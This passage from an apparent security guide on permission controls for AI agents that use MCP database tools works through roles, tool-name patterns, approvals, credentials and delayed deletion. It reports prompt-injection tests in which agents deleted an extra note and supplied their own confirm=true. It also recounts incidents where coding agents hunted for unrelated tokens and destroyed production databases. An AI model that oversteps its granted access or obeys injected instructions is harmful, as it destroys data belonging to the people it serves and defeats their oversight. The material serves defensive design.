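People could also get around the intersection of permissions by opening a report that the agent made for someone with broader rights. The server therefore makes each new report visible only to the person who requested it, who can decide whether to share it.

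### When an analyst needs something deleted

Suppose the agent finds 40 duplicate orders and the manager asks it to delete them. The request is legitimate, but the analyst role doesn't allow deletions, so the agent writes a report listing the order numbers and the reason for deleting them. A person or agent with the order-desk role then checks each order and deletes it, subject to that role's rules.

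This is an example of separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive job so that no one can complete it alone. At many companies, for example, one employee requests a payment and another approves it. The division would offer no protection if one agent could switch freely between the two roles.

The order-desk agent receives only the order numbers and looks up everything else itself. If the analyst agent had read a hostile comment, passing on its whole conversation would expose the order-desk agent to the same attack.

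If nobody at the order desk is available, the company can briefly switch the analyst agent to the order-desk role. The new role has to replace the analyst role, because the analyst role's denials would still apply if the agent held both. The agent starts a new conversation and may delete only the listed orders, with approval from someone other than the manager who asked. The stricter sample policy in mosiddi's post requires two approvals for a deletion, with a 30-minute time limit.

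Del Rosario and colleagues describe a more flexible arrangement in CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents. A `DataAnalyst` agent gets read-only access for a quarterly summary, then write access when its next task is to update customer records. This is better than leaving write access on all the time. But a manager agent creates the tasks and sets their limits, so permissions depend on a model's judgement. If a task has no tool list, the worker gets every tool it has been assigned. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend adding fixed roles, which CrewAI didn't yet have in 2025, as an outer limit.

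### Roles that inherit too much

Administrators often build one role on top of another to save work. If `data-analyst` inherited from a general `staff-agent` role, any permission later added to `staff-agent` would also apply to `data-analyst`. The explicit denials would block a new deletion tool named `db.delete_archive`, but not one named `db.clean_up`. The company therefore lists every permission for each agent role and doesn't let agent roles inherit.

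PostgreSQL accounts can inherit the right to destroy tables too. If `analyst_agent` belonged to a group that owned the monthly summary tables, it could drop them, even though no grant lists that right. The account also receives any privilege an administrator grants to `PUBLIC`, which includes every account in the database.

Sample settings can be just as permissive. Microsoft's (2026) announcement of SQL MCP Server includes a command that exposes a `Customers` table with the permission `anonymous:*`, which allows every action without a login. That setting is convenient for trying out the software, but anyone who copied it to a live system would put the customer list at risk.

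Google Cloud's instructions for its read-only SQL tool suggest using another tool, `update_user`, to grant database roles to users who lack the ones they need. Their example is `cloudsqlsuperuser`, a role with broad permissions. An agent with both tools could follow this advice and expand its own permissions. The analyst role should therefore never include a tool that changes accounts or roles.

### Six sample calls

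These calls come from agents in the analyst role, working for a manager who is allowed to see all sales data. The role test includes any conditions on a call's arguments.

| Call | Agent's score | Role test | Trust test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `db.query`: revenue by region | 520 | Pass | Pass (minimum 400) | Runs |
| `report.write`: a report in the finance team's folder | 720 | Fail | Pass (minimum 400) | Denied |
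| `db.export_csv`: 2,000 rows from `analyst.orders` | 720 | Pass | Pass (minimum 700) | Waits for approval |
| `message.send`: a report to a supplier | 650 | Pass | Fail (minimum 700) | Denied |
| `db.drop_table`: an old sales table | 980 | Fail | Pass (minimum 900) | Denied |
| `db.query`: `SELECT cancel_order(1042)` | 720 | Pass | Pass (minimum 400) | Allowed, but the database refuses |

The agent's score is too low for it to ask a person to approve the message to the supplier. It can still save the text as a report for the manager to send.

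The attempt to cancel an order passes both tests because the role includes `db.query`, the score is high enough and the rule has no condition on the SQL. The database rejects it because the analyst account doesn't have permission to call `cancel_order`. If the company had left PostgreSQL's default in place, let the function run with its owner's permissions and skipped the read-only transaction, the query would have cancelled the order.

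## Why tool-name patterns miss dangerous calls

Six of the company's twelve tools can destroy data: `db.update_rows`, `db.delete_rows`, `db.drop_table`, `db.truncate_table`, `backup.purge` and `sql.execute`. An administrator who denied `*delete*`, which matches any name containing "delete", would block only one of them, `db.delete_rows`. The pattern would also block `db.list_deleted_rows`, which only reads data.

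| Denied patterns | Destructive tools caught | Destructive tools missed | Harmless tools blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| `*delete*` | 1 of 6 | The other five | `db.list_deleted_rows` |
| `*delete*`, `*drop*`, `*truncate*`, `*purge*` | 4 of 6 | `db.update_rows`, `sql.execute` | `db.list_deleted_rows` |

Adding `*update*` and `*execute*` would catch all six. But only someone who had looked through the inventory would know to add them, and that person could write the six exact names instead. The longer list can also miss tools added later. If the database team adds `db.merge_customers`, which combines duplicate customer records and deletes the leftovers, none of the six patterns will match it.

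The count covers only destruction. `db.export_csv` and `message.send`, which the company rates high for confidentiality, don't match any of the patterns either.

The company's own rules avoid most of these errors by matching exact tool names and denying everything else. But even an exact name can mislead readers about what a tool does in several ways.

### A name does not state an effect

MCP has no way to check a tool's name or description against its code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They asked the model separately whether each description matched the code and whether it didn't, then used a further prompt to settle any disagreement between the answers. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at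 least one such tool. On a test set of real tools, 96% of the mismatches that the method reported were genuine.

Many of these mismatches wouldn't matter to a permission rule. In the most common kind, the description overstated what the code could do. But about a quarter, or roughly 470 tools, had side effects that the description left out. Some tools also lacked a promised safeguard. One is described as running SQL "safely" on a salaries database, but its code runs any statement it receives and saves the changes. Its function is called `query_data`, so a rule allowing `*query*` would let the tool through if it has the same name. Another is described as asking for the user's approval before submitting a trading order, but its code submits the order without asking.

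A vague verb in a tool's name, such as `execute`, `process` or `sync`, is a warning sign. Comparing each pattern's matches in the inventory with the damage ratings is a more reliable check, because it shows any destructive tool that a denial misses and any harmless tool that it blocks.

The repair is to write rules about effects. The company already has a damage rating for every tool, so it could replace the analyst role's five denials with one:

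```yaml
- {damage: high or above, roles: [data-analyst], effect: deny}
```

This covers all six destructive tools, whatever their names. It also covers `db.merge_customers` from the start if the company treats unrated tools as critical. The company has to rate the tools itself, because a server's annotations are only as trustworthy as the server.

Rating tools takes work because someone has to read each tool's code or try the tool on test data. For a bought tool with no published code, testing may be the only option. A mistake also has wider consequences than before, because if someone gives a destructive tool a low rating, every rule that relies on the rating will be wrong about that tool.

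### The danger is often in the arguments

A tool-name pattern can't distinguish a harmless call to `sql.execute` from a destructive one, because both calls use the same name. The schema usually shows which tools have this problem. They accept an argument that another program will run, such as a SQL statement, or one that specifies a destination, such as a file path or an email address.

Splitting the tool into narrower ones, as the company did with `db.query`, is the best repair when it's possible. Otherwise the rule needs a condition on the argument, which should list the permitted values because it's hard to list every forbidden one. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 command denylists from coding-agent projects. For each of seven kinds of file operation, they found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that aimed to block it failed to do so fully.

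The company's export rules show why an allowlist fails more safely. One rule denies `db.export_csv` when the `table` argument is `payroll`. Another lets analysts request an export only when `table` begins with `analyst.`. If a server update renamed the argument from `table` to `source`, neither rule would match, and the default would refuse the export. If the analysts' rule had instead permitted every table except payroll, the same update would have let them request payroll exports.

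Argument conditions need maintenance because they depend on the server's exact names and formats. After the update in this example, analysts couldn't export anything until someone corrected the rule.

An allowlist isn't sufficient either. It permits every call that matches its conditions, so dangerous calls can get through if those conditions are too broad. It also relies on each listed name still referring to the tool that somebody reviewed.

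### A wildcard admits tools that don't exist yet

The maintainers of Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines, advise administrators to avoid wildcard permissions where possible. They warn that a wildcard grants rights to "all object types which are created in the future" as well as those that exist now.

The same is true of an allow rule for `db.*`. It covers eight of the company's tools today and would cover `db.merge_customers` as soon as the server offered it. MCP servers can change their tool lists at any time. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* examined 1,470 servers in 2025 and found that only 226 declared that their lists could change. A server that doesn't declare this may still add a tool, so an application can't count on being notified.

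Anyone who wants the convenience of a wildcard can expand it before release. A script asks the server for its tools, replaces `db.*` with the exact names that match, and shows a person what has changed since the last release:

```text
allow db.*     8 tools at last release, 9 now
  + db.merge_customers     not yet rated
```

The enforcement point loads only the expanded list, so the new tool stays blocked until someone rates and approves it. A rise in the number of matches is the sign to look for.

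This adds a review to every server update and makes agents wait for new tools. Most servers in Microsoft's survey had four tools or fewer, so the work is light for most servers. But the largest had 256, and a reviewer may approve a list that long without reading it.

### Suppliers choose the names

Two servers can offer tools with the same name. A Microsoft survey found 775 tools with colliding names, including `search` on 32 servers and `execute_query` on 11. MCP had no formal namespaces, which would have tied each name to its server, so some applications added their own prefixes.

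Putting the server's name in front of a tool's name helps only if the application uses that prefix when it runs the call. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) tested Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor added the prefix, but when two servers offered the same tool, it always ran the one from the server listed first in its settings, whichever the model had chosen. With such a fault, the enforcement point could approve one tool while the application ran another.

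Someone may also imitate a tool on purpose. Narajala and colleagues call this "tool squatting", after the practice of registering a web address that resembles a well-known one. An outsider might run a server disguised as a trusted service. An insider might register a fake tool or rewrite the description of a real one, so that agents send data where they shouldn't.

The repair for both problems is to give each tool an identity that its supplier doesn't control. The company keeps a register with an entry like this for each tool:

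```yaml
tool_id: T-08
name: db.delete_rows
server: sales-db          # proved by its certificate
build: 4.2.1
fingerprint: 9c41e7...    # of the approved definition
damage: high
confidentiality: low
```

Rules refer to the `tool_id`. The enforcement point finds the entry for that ID, checks that the server on the other end of the connection holds the right certificate (a digital document that lets a server prove its identity), and sends the call over that same connection. A second tool called `db.delete_rows` on another server would have no entry, so the enforcement point would refuse calls to it.

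Narajala and colleagues propose a fuller version for large organizations. Administrators register every agent and every tool. An agent must log in to the registry before it can search for tools, and it gets back only those that its policy may allow. Unregistered impostors don't appear in the results. The registry can sign tool descriptions so that agents can detect tampering. When an agent requests a tool, the registry checks the request and issues a temporary credential for that tool alone.

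The design has drawbacks, most of which Narajala and colleagues acknowledge. Every new tool has to wait for an administrator's approval, and agents lose access to their tools if the registry goes down. The design also depends on trustworthy administrators, although in one of the two attacks the paper works through, a rogue administrator registers a malicious server. Requiring two people to approve each entry, which the paper mentions as an option, would reduce that risk. Narajala and colleagues have not yet tested the registry against simulated attacks.

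How much of this a company needs depends partly on how common imitation is, and there is little evidence on that. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random and got 195 to run. Among their 2,766 tools, no two from different authors had nearly identical descriptions. This is mildly reassuring, but the draw covered less than 2% of the 24,135 servers in the registry census, so it would seldom have included both a tool and its copy. Even if imitation is rare, a targeted copy can succeed by fooling a single victim.

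Checking for lookalike names takes little effort. Microsoft says in an April 2026 post that its Agent Governance Toolkit scans tool definitions, before the model sees them, for names that resemble trusted ones.

### A tool can change after approval

A register entry describes a tool as it was when someone approved it. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, the protocol has no built-in integrity check for tool definitions, and applications don't alert users when a definition changes.

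MCP servers often change between versions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. 40.6% had at least one silent change, where the description or destination changed under the same identifiers. 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same registry name.

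Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an application can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Of the servers that changed, at least half first did so within a day. These figures exclude changes to individual tools because the registry doesn't record tool definitions.

A stored fingerprint can detect a changed definition. It is the output of a hash function, which turns text into a short code that will almost certainly be different if anyone alters a single character:

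fingerprint = hash(name, description, argument schema, annotations)

The enforcement point recalculates the fingerprint whenever the server sends its tool list and suspends any tool whose fingerprint no longer matches. Kraishan also recommends recording the server's host and a fingerprint of its software package at installation, then later showing the user any differences.

Suspensions triggered by changes to a tool's description will include false alarms. In Kraishan's data, 36.4% of the servers had rewritten their own descriptions at least once. If developers reword tool descriptions as often, many suspensions will be over spelling or style. The company can't ignore the wording, because the model reads it when choosing a tool, but it can speed up the review by showing the old and new text side by side.

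A definition fingerprint also can't detect new behaviour behind an unchanged definition. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent test calls to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently even though the researchers had fixed the software versions, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled. The new responses weren't necessarily harmful, but they show that fixing the version doesn't guarantee that a tool will keep behaving the same way.

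One proposed remedy is to record a tool's responses to a set of test calls at approval, then repeat a random selection of those calls later and compare the responses. With 64 test calls and an exact comparison, the method refused every replacement tool whose changed behaviour the test calls could reveal. For two tools, none of the test calls touched the part that had changed, so the replacements always passed. When an agent used the method, replaced tools corrupted 9 of 16 tasks, down from 15.

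Test calls suit tools that only read data. Calling `db.drop_table` on the live database would delete a table, so the company has to test it on a copy. Because the company runs its own database server, it can also record a fingerprint of the exact build and refuse to start any other, which it can't do for a tool that runs on a supplier's machines.

### Permitted calls can combine harmfully

All of these repairs examine one call at a time. In its list of the Agent Governance Toolkit's limitations, Microsoft gives the example of a policy that permits both `read_database` and `send_slack_message`. An agent can then read the customer list and post it in a public channel, and the toolkit doesn't connect the two calls. Microsoft said in its April post that it planned to add rules about sequences of calls but that they weren't available yet.

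Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, looked for harmful combinations of tools in 10,121 MCP servers, using a scanner that combines code analysis with a language model. The scanner reported 27,123 possible flaws, and 8,422 of them (31%) required a chain of tools. The researchers tried to reproduce a sample of the reports from 100 servers, and confirmed 19 of 20 about chains and 105 of 130 about single tools. When they ran the final tool of each confirmed chain alone, it never caused the harm, so a review of that tool by itself could easily have approved it.

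Twenty chains is a small sample, and the 31% is a share of the scanner's reports, not of servers. The scanner also checked only for combinations of tools on the same server, so it couldn't count ones like Microsoft's example if the database and messaging service were on separate servers.

Agents can combine their permissions too. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one by one misses this, and proposes a way to look for risky combinations before anyone deploys the agents. If agent A can write to something that agent B reads, A may influence what B does. The analysis therefore counts B's permissions as part of A's reach, provided that the link scores at or above a threshold the company sets. The score is the largest distance d between anything A can write and anything B can read:

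d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit in the company's hierarchy that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with sensitivity. Resources in different departments are therefore at least 0.5 apart, and those in the same department are at most 0.25 apart.

The score can be too low to flag a dangerous link within one department. The company's order-desk agent takes order numbers from the analyst agent's reports and can delete those orders. If both agents use only the sales department's resources, the link scores at most 0.25, which is below a threshold of 0.4. Parisel says the distance doesn't measure how severe an operation is. The company would have to set a lower threshold or check separately for links to agents that can destroy data.

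A single role may be dangerous if it has one tool that reads private data and another that sends or publishes, like the analyst role's `db.query` and `message.send`. A person approves each message, but the approver may not know where its contents came from.

The repair is to limit where data may go after the agent has read it. The enforcement point keeps a record of what each conversation has read, and a rule can then refer to that record:

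```yaml
- {pattern: message.send, when: {recipient: outside, has_read: analyst.order_comments}, roles: all, effect: deny}
```

Once the agent has read customers' comments, it can't send anything outside the company for the rest of that conversation. Any report it saves must also carry a record that it read them, or the agent could open the report in a later conversation and send the same text.

This will block some harmless messages. A manager who asks about complaints and then wants the agent to send a supplier a delivery date will have to start a new conversation. The database server also has to send the enforcement point a list of the views each query used, which requires extra programming for every tool that reads data.

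Microsoft suggests simpler measures in the meantime, including limits on the number of calls, restrictions on the outside domains an agent can contact, and text patterns that detect personal data in outgoing messages. Restricting domains is probably the most useful because it doesn't depend on the content of the message. A text pattern can match a card number, but it's unlikely to detect a summary of a confidential personnel file.

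### What patterns do well

Patterns are still worth using. A manager can understand `deny backup.*`, and an auditor can run it over the inventory to see exactly what it covers. It also produces the same result every time, whereas an agent guided only by written safety instructions broke policy in about 27% of adversarial cases in an internal Microsoft test.

Patterns are also fast. Microsoft reports that its toolkit evaluates a policy in less than 0.1 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to write the call. When agents on different machines communicate, the full set of checks takes 5 to 50 milliseconds, but most of that time is spent verifying identities and crossing the network.

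Name patterns work best in denials, where a false match does little harm, so the company keeps its wildcards there. It also uses patterns to sort new tools for review. When a supplier's server arrives with 90 tools, a search for `*delete*`, `*drop*`, `*truncate*` and `*purge*` puts the tools most likely to be dangerous at the top of the list. On the company's own inventory, that search would have put four of the six destructive tools first, along with `db.list_deleted_rows`, which a reviewer could dismiss in a minute. The reviewer still has to rate the remaining tools, which would include `db.update_rows` and `sql.execute`.

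## Approvals, credentials and backups behind the rules

Under the company's rules, a person must approve every export, outgoing message and table deletion. This protects the data only if the person understands the request and the call passes through the enforcement point. An agent that finds a password in a file can bypass the rules, so the company also has to limit which credentials an agent can reach and keep copies of its data where no agent can delete them.

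### What an approval request should contain

Approval prompts often show a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

Suppose the company has a maintenance agent whose role lets it request table deletions. A request to drop an old table should look something like this:

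```text
Delete the table sales_2019 and all 48,210 rows in it
Environment:   PRODUCTION (server sales-db)
Undo:          only from last night's backup
Requested by:  maintenance agent, for the head of sales
Expires:       14:30 today. No answer means refusal.
```

The enforcement point and the database server supply all of this text. If the agent wrote it, a prompt injection could make the agent describe a live table as an unused test copy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution, in which an automated checker doesn't receive the agent's own messages, so they can't influence its decisions.

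The "Undo" line follows a recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. The study suggests that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action, and give stronger warnings or ask for an extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult.

An approval should cover only the call that the person read about. When someone approves a request, the enforcement point stores a fingerprint of it:

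fingerprint = hash(tool, arguments, server, requester, expiry time)

The server recalculates the fingerprint when the call runs and refuses the call if anything has changed, so an approval to drop `sales_2019` doesn't allow the agent to drop `sales_2026`. The agent can use each approval only once. The server also checks the row count again just before the deletion, in case somebody has added data.

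In older versions of Prisma, a tool for managing databases, the flag `--accept-data-loss` accepted any data loss a command caused. Madden (2026), who writes for Prisma's own blog, reports in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the equivalent flag in Prisma 8 accepts only the deletions listed in the current plan.

Approvals also need a deadline. The sample policy in mosiddi's post on the Agent Governance Toolkit requires two approvals within 30 minutes for any action matching `delete_*` or `write_production_*`. An action called `drop_table` would not match either pattern, so the company instead requires two approvers for every tool it rates critical.

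A thirty-minute approval window gives two people at their desks enough time to respond, but a request made overnight will expire. A request to delete a table should expire, because a table that nobody needed on Monday may be in use by Friday. Sample code from Cloudflare, which hosts agents, waits up to seven days before escalating or rejecting a request, which is too long for a table deletion.

### How often nobody asks

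Under MCP, either the application or the server can ask a person for approval before a tool runs. The server does this through "elicitation", sending a question for the application to show the user. Many applications don't support elicitation, and the server has no way to check whether the application has already asked.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the two sides together. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, made up of the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. A program searched the code for potentially destructive tools, meaning those that could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models then labelled 366 of these tools, with a third settling disagreements, and classed 269 as destructive. Two human annotators checked a sample of 60 tools and agreed with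 the models about the type of confirmation for 58 of them.

The researchers estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). Another 8.9% require a confirmation that the model can supply itself, such as the argument `confirm=true`. Only 0.7% prompt a person for confirmation by default.

Even those questions may not protect anyone if the application can't relay them. The researchers found 168 tools that use elicitation by default. When the question can't be relayed, 30 of them go ahead anyway, including one that deletes a whole database. Another 100 accept a confirmation from the model, and 38 refuse.

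Yao and colleagues traced the default path of a tool call through 25 applications and 16 toolkits for building agents, all popular and open source. None of the toolkits had an approval step switched on by default, and neither did 16 of the applications. Of the other nine applications, seven asked before ordinary calls, one decided from the tool's annotations, and one left the decision to a language model.

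Pairing the destructive tools with the 25 applications, the researchers found that 60.7% of pairs had no enforced approval. They then calculated the effect of three possible changes:

| Scenario | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses because it can't ask | User must approve a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
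| Every application asks unless the tool's annotations mark it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Changing the applications' defaults helps most, but users would have to approve far more harmless calls. The 82.6% covers only harmless tools that the search program flagged as possibly destructive. The 5.4% is also too low for tools in general, because the program missed many destructive tools. With those included, the figure for all 41 programs is at least 10.6%.

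The researchers also tested whether missing approvals matter in practice. A user asked an agent to delete one note, and the list of notes contained an injected instruction to delete a second note about tax records. Four of five low-cost models deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. When the tool required `confirm=true`, the models often supplied it even though the injected text didn't tell them to, and 127 of 169 such attempts succeeded. An approval that the agent can give itself therefore does not reliably stop an agent that has already decided to act.

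The headline figures describe default settings, which companies can change. They also weight every tool-application pair equally, however many people use it. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the 60.7% figure to 47.5%. The models that labelled the tools classified some reversible actions as destructive.

Majeed and colleagues got a similar result in July 2026 by a different method. Yao and colleagues checked whether an approval step was on by default, while Majeed and colleagues looked for one anywhere in an application's code, which gave the 37.2% mentioned earlier. They derived their categories by hand from 50 applications and used a language model to label the rest. In a manual check of 30 applications, 96.5% of the labels were accurate.

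The largest group of applications, 40.0%, kept logs and let users switch tools on and off, but didn't ask for approval before a call. Another 20.0% had neither switches nor approvals, so the model could run any connected tool. The 37.2% may overstate how many users get to approve each call, because some of the applications stop asking once a user chooses "always allow".

The company controls both sides, so it can avoid the problem of each relying on the other. The enforcement point attaches a signed record of the approval to the call, and the database server refuses to drop a table without that record. If a developer later connects an application with no approval step, that application can't drop tables.

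### Approval by habit

Neither study measured whether people read the requests they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

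The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own data. The fall during a session is harder to explain that way, since the stakes were the same throughout.

A second approver adds less than one might hope. If two people each caught dangerous requests at the testers' average rate, independently of each other, together they would catch about 25%:

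1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 0.25

After 50 prompts each, they would catch about 10%. In practice the second person may relax because the first has already approved, which would lower these figures further.

People who get too many prompts also switch them off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 damage reports involved actions that the user had set the software to approve automatically. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval can be a sign of fatigue, so software shouldn't assume it shows growing trust in the agent.

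One remedy is to have a language model screen each call, which for routine coding worked clearly better than relying on a tired person. In the same experiment, Claude Code's auto mode, which screens calls this way, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so adding their judgment would have raised the total to 943.

This is the vendor's own evaluation of its product, and other tests were less favourable. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the agent's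 authority when prompts were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The company uses an automated check to refuse tool calls or send them to a person, but never to replace an approval that the rules require. It also keeps approval requests rare. When a job involves many similar actions, such as deleting 40 duplicate orders, one request lists them all.

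People may also pay more attention when asked to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But people reject plans for many reasons besides safety, so the higher rate is stronger evidence that they engage with plans than that they spot dangerous ones.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the events the next day:

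1. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, which PocketOS used for testing.
2. It ran into a credential that didn't match, and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for a credential that would let it do this and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
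4. It sent a single `volumeDelete` request straight to Railway's programming interface. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
5. The backups stored on the same volume disappeared with it. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old copy and spent the day helping its clients rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

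The agent's instructions forbade destructive git commands, which change stored code, unless the user asked for them. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the instruction didn't prevent the deletion.

Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the credential as an AWS key, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token. They disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited that token's permissions. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project and environment, but acknowledged that the setup process didn't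 make the choice obvious.

Both may be partly right. Apart from permissions for third-party apps, the options Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works but not what it can do there. So even the narrowest token for managing production domains might have been able to delete the production volume.

Railway eventually recovered the data, as Crane announced in a message of 27 April reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway kept separate "disaster backups" at another site, but after the deletion its interface made backups look unavailable. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that staff restored the data within 30 minutes of his connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). By then, PocketOS had spent more than a day not knowing whether the data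 could be recovered.

### A production database used as a disposable one

Three months later, an agent caused a similar accident without searching for credentials. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records that a Claude Opus 5 coding agent erased the live database of a developer's personal project on 28 July 2026. The accounts are all based on the developer's own posts, but Prisma's explanation of its software supports the mechanism they describe.

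The developer had given the agent access to the production database and let it run commands and repair problems on its own. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` to compare two versions of the database's structure. This command can use a "shadow database", a disposable copy in which Prisma replays earlier changes. Madden explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The agent entered the production database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma dropped all 22 production tables.

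In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reports that the lost data included users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then began rebuilding the tables from outdated files that omitted two of the tables. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from backups.

Anthropic's log of incidents in its own work includes an agent that searched settings files for other tokens after a login failed. Anthropic also says its automated check should catch agents that mistake a shared resource for a test resource.

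### Which controls would have worked

| Control | PocketOS | July 2026 case |
|---|---|---|
| Deny tools with "delete" in the name | No, because the agent sent the request from a command line | No, because the command was called `migrate diff` |
| Approval that shows only the command | Unlikely, because the request identified the volume by a code | Unlikely, because "diff" suggests a comparison |
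| Approval that shows "production" and the effect | Probably, if the approver read it | Probably, if the approver read it |
| Token that expires after the task it was made for | Yes, because the old token would have stopped working | No, because the developer granted access for the current task |
| Credentials that work only on test systems | Yes | Yes |
| 48-hour delay before deleting a volume | The call would have gone through, but staff could have undone it | No, because Prisma dropped tables inside the database |
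| Backups the agent can't delete | They would have limited the loss, and eventually did | They would have limited the loss |

A minimum trust level would also have failed in both cases, because neither agent had to pass through an enforcement point. Of the controls that prevent the damage, only separate credentials work in both cases without relying on someone to pay attention.

### Credentials that fit one task

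The company's agents never hold a database password. When the enforcement point allows a call, it requests a temporary login for the relevant role and environment and passes it to the database server. The server runs the call, closes the connection and discards the login. It has to close the connection explicitly because in PostgreSQL an expired password prevents new logins but doesn't end open sessions.

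Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit doesn't track which credentials an agent holds or revoke them between tasks, so companies that use it have to arrange this separately. Otherwise, an agent that gets an email token for one task still has it during the next, when an attacker might take control of the agent. Microsoft recommends short-lived credentials from an external secrets manager, a service that stores passwords and issues temporary ones.

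Expiring tokens quickly mainly protects against forgotten ones, like the token at PocketOS. It offers little protection during a task. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a new five-minute token with the same permissions would have lasted long enough. Restricting what a token can do, and where, therefore matters more than making it expire quickly.

Test and production systems have separate accounts, passwords and networks. An agent working on a test database has no production address to paste into the wrong field, and if it guessed one, the connection would fail. The company also searches the folders that its coding agents can read and removes any stored tokens. It might miss some, so it also limits the tokens themselves.

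Separation makes some work slower. A developer whose agent has designed a change to the production database can't let the agent apply it. The change goes through a release system, which first runs it on a copy and then waits for approval. Prisma has announced a similar service that takes a backup just before each change and doesn't require the developer or the agent to have the database's password. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the production credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

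### Delayed deletion

At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway already had a 48-hour delay for volumes that people deleted through its website. Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that the software marks the volume with a future deletion time and emails the administrators. If someone cancels before then, the software restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data at that time.

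The agent's request went to an older part of the programming interface that didn't have the delay. Railway has since added the delay there and now also delays deletion of the backups. Such a gap can easily arise because the published code deletes a volume immediately if a request doesn't ask for a delay or lacks certain details. A safer design would delay every deletion unless someone with special permission asked for an immediate one.

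The company builds the delay into `db.drop_table`. The tool now moves the table to `pending_deletion`, a part of the database that no agent's account can access, and a scheduled job drops it later. Applications that look for the table in its old place fail at once, so somebody is likely to notice a mistake while it's still easy to fix. For `db.truncate_table`, the server moves the full table in the same way and puts an empty copy in its place.

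The company sets the delay at 14 days because a 48-hour delay could run out over a weekend. The longer delay uses more storage and keeps data the company wants to erase for two more weeks.

With the delay, the company could lower its damage rating for both tools from critical to high, since staff can recover everything if they act in time. It keeps the stricter rules until someone has restored a table. The delay doesn't cover `sql.execute`, which can still drop a table directly. It doesn't cover wrong updates either, so staff still rely on the change log for those.

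### Backups out of the agent's reach

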